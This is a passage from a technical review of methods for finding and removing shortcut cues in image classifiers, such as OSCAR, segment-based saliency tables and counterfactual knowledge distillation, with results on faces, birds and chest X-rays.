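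Finding a cue encoded in a network does not show that the network relies on it. Achara and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a patient's sex from the internal representations of chest X-ray networks. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.924 for the ResNet-50 with skewed training and 0.909 for the one with balanced training. Both networks encoded the patient's sex, but the one with skewed training was much less accurate for its worst group.

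### Heatmaps as measurements over many images

Even if a single heatmap is unreliable, averages over many may contain useful information. Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR to test this statistically. To find out whether a network that predicts hair colour uses gender as a shortcut, they train a second network to predict hair colour from gender-balanced data and a third to predict gender. For each network, they divide the heatmaps into regions, rank the regions by average heat in every image and take each region's median rank across images.

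They then measure whether the audited network's ranking resembles the gender network's in ways that the balanced network can't explain. They fit a straight line that predicts the audited network's ranks from the balanced network's, do the same for the gender network, and correlate what is left over. The result is called a partial correlation. An invented example with four regions shows the calculation, where rank 1 means the most heat:

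| Region | Balanced network | Audited network | Gender network | Audited, left over | Gender, left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eyes | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Jaw | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The partial correlation is 0.98. The jaw contributes most because both networks rank it much higher than the balanced network's ranking would predict.

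With extremely skewed training data, the partial correlations were between 0.85 and 0.97 for faces and between 0.76 and 0.92 for chest X-rays. As Achara and colleagues made the training data more balanced, the correlations fell to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. Comparing three networks should also help with the false alarms that Clark and colleagues found, because if a watermark is highlighted in every network's heatmap, much of that effect cancels out.

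The significance tests are less convincing. To see how large a correlation could arise by chance, Achara and colleagues shuffled the regions 10,000 times. But Grad-CAM, their main attribution method, enlarges a coarse grid, so neighbouring regions tend to have similar heat. Shuffling removes this similarity between neighbours, which probably makes the observed correlation look more unusual than it is.

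Intervening in the network provides stronger evidence. In one experiment on faces, strengthening a ResNet-50's features in regions linked to hair colour and weakening them in regions linked to gender raised accuracy in the worst group from 21% to 75%. Shuffling the map that guided these changes left accuracy at 21% on average, so the locations mattered. The method had little effect on chest X-rays. A map can't guide such a repair well if the cue is spread over the whole image, as sex-related differences in X-rays may be.

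*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* uses a segmentation model to find and name regions such as "mane" and "watermark". Its tables group heat by region name instead of position, so they avoid SpRAy's problem with cues that appear in different places.

In the test with planted watermarks, the networks had to distinguish zebras from horses. The watermarks began to stand out in the tables when about 15% of the zebra training images had one. Even at 25%, accuracy on test images with and without a watermark differed by only 3.6 percentage points. The tables therefore seem to detect the shortcut at a lower rate than a direct test of accuracy does. However, accuracy changes only when the predicted label does, so comparing the zebra score with and without the watermark might have revealed the shortcut at an equally low rate.

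*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* extends OSCAR to shortcuts that appear in different places in different images. It computes maps of shortcut and task regions for each image and sorts them into eight recurring patterns. As a check, it masks one eighth of each image. The table gives the change in a ResNet-50's accuracy, in percentage points, when the patterns determine which regions to mask.

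| Dataset | Shortcut regions masked | Task regions masked | Random regions masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | −0.7 | −10.5 | −2.4 |
| CheXpert | +0.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Waterbirds | +1.3 | −26.5 | −8.7 |
| Camelyon17 | −4.1 | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | −0.3 | −2.5 | −3.6 |

In the face and bird photographs, the maps clearly located regions the network needed. For tumour tissue and skin lesions, masking the task regions was about as harmful as masking random ones.

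The evidence about the shortcut regions is weaker. On CheXpert, masking them narrowed the accuracy gap between patient groups by 5.9 points, but masking random regions narrowed it by 5.7. A small effect is also ambiguous. On Waterbirds, the background fills most of the picture, so a network can still use it after an eighth of the image is masked. The paper calls the masking tests "not conclusive", partly because masked images may be out of distribution.

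All three methods also require someone to suspect the cue. OSCAR and its extension need every training image labelled with the suspected attribute, and the segment tables can list only parts the segmentation model finds and names. In the zebra example, the researchers had added "watermark" to the list themselves.

### Repairing a network with eight examples

Delzer and Bender tested whether researchers can remove a shortcut when they have little data, as is common in medicine. Most of their experiments used 800 images for training and 200 validation images for choosing between versions of a network. The cue matched the label so often that the smallest groups had only eight training images and two validation images.

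They compared five correction methods. Two are standard and don't use explanations. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with large errors, and deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, find the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes this direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network to be less sensitive to it.

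The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), was the most consistently effective. It starts with an image and searches for a small, realistic change that makes the network switch its label. A teacher, such as a radiologist, then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If the network reports a tumour but the radiologist still sees a healthy patient, CFKD adds the edited X-ray to the training set with the label "healthy". Training on many such examples teaches the network that the edited feature doesn't determine the label.

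Methods that use explanations generally did better than the other two, but the small validation set made every method hard to tune. With two images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right half the time in that group has a 25% chance of getting both right and scoring 100%. Four of the methods also need to know which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, but this was unreliable because SpRAy works poorly when the groups are very unequal.

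CFKD doesn't need these labels because it searches for changes that affect the output instead of starting with a named cue. It also provides a measure of reliance:

feedback accuracy = edits that change the correct label / all edits that change the network's label

If a radiologist agrees with the network on only 30 of 100 edited X-rays, the feedback accuracy is 0.3, and the other 70 show what else can change the network's answer. Many of them might contain a small new cross, even if nobody had suspected that crosses affected the network. But the search can only find changes that the image generator can make, and the generator may change several things at once. If it adds a cross and also darkens the lungs, the hospital still has to test the two changes separately.
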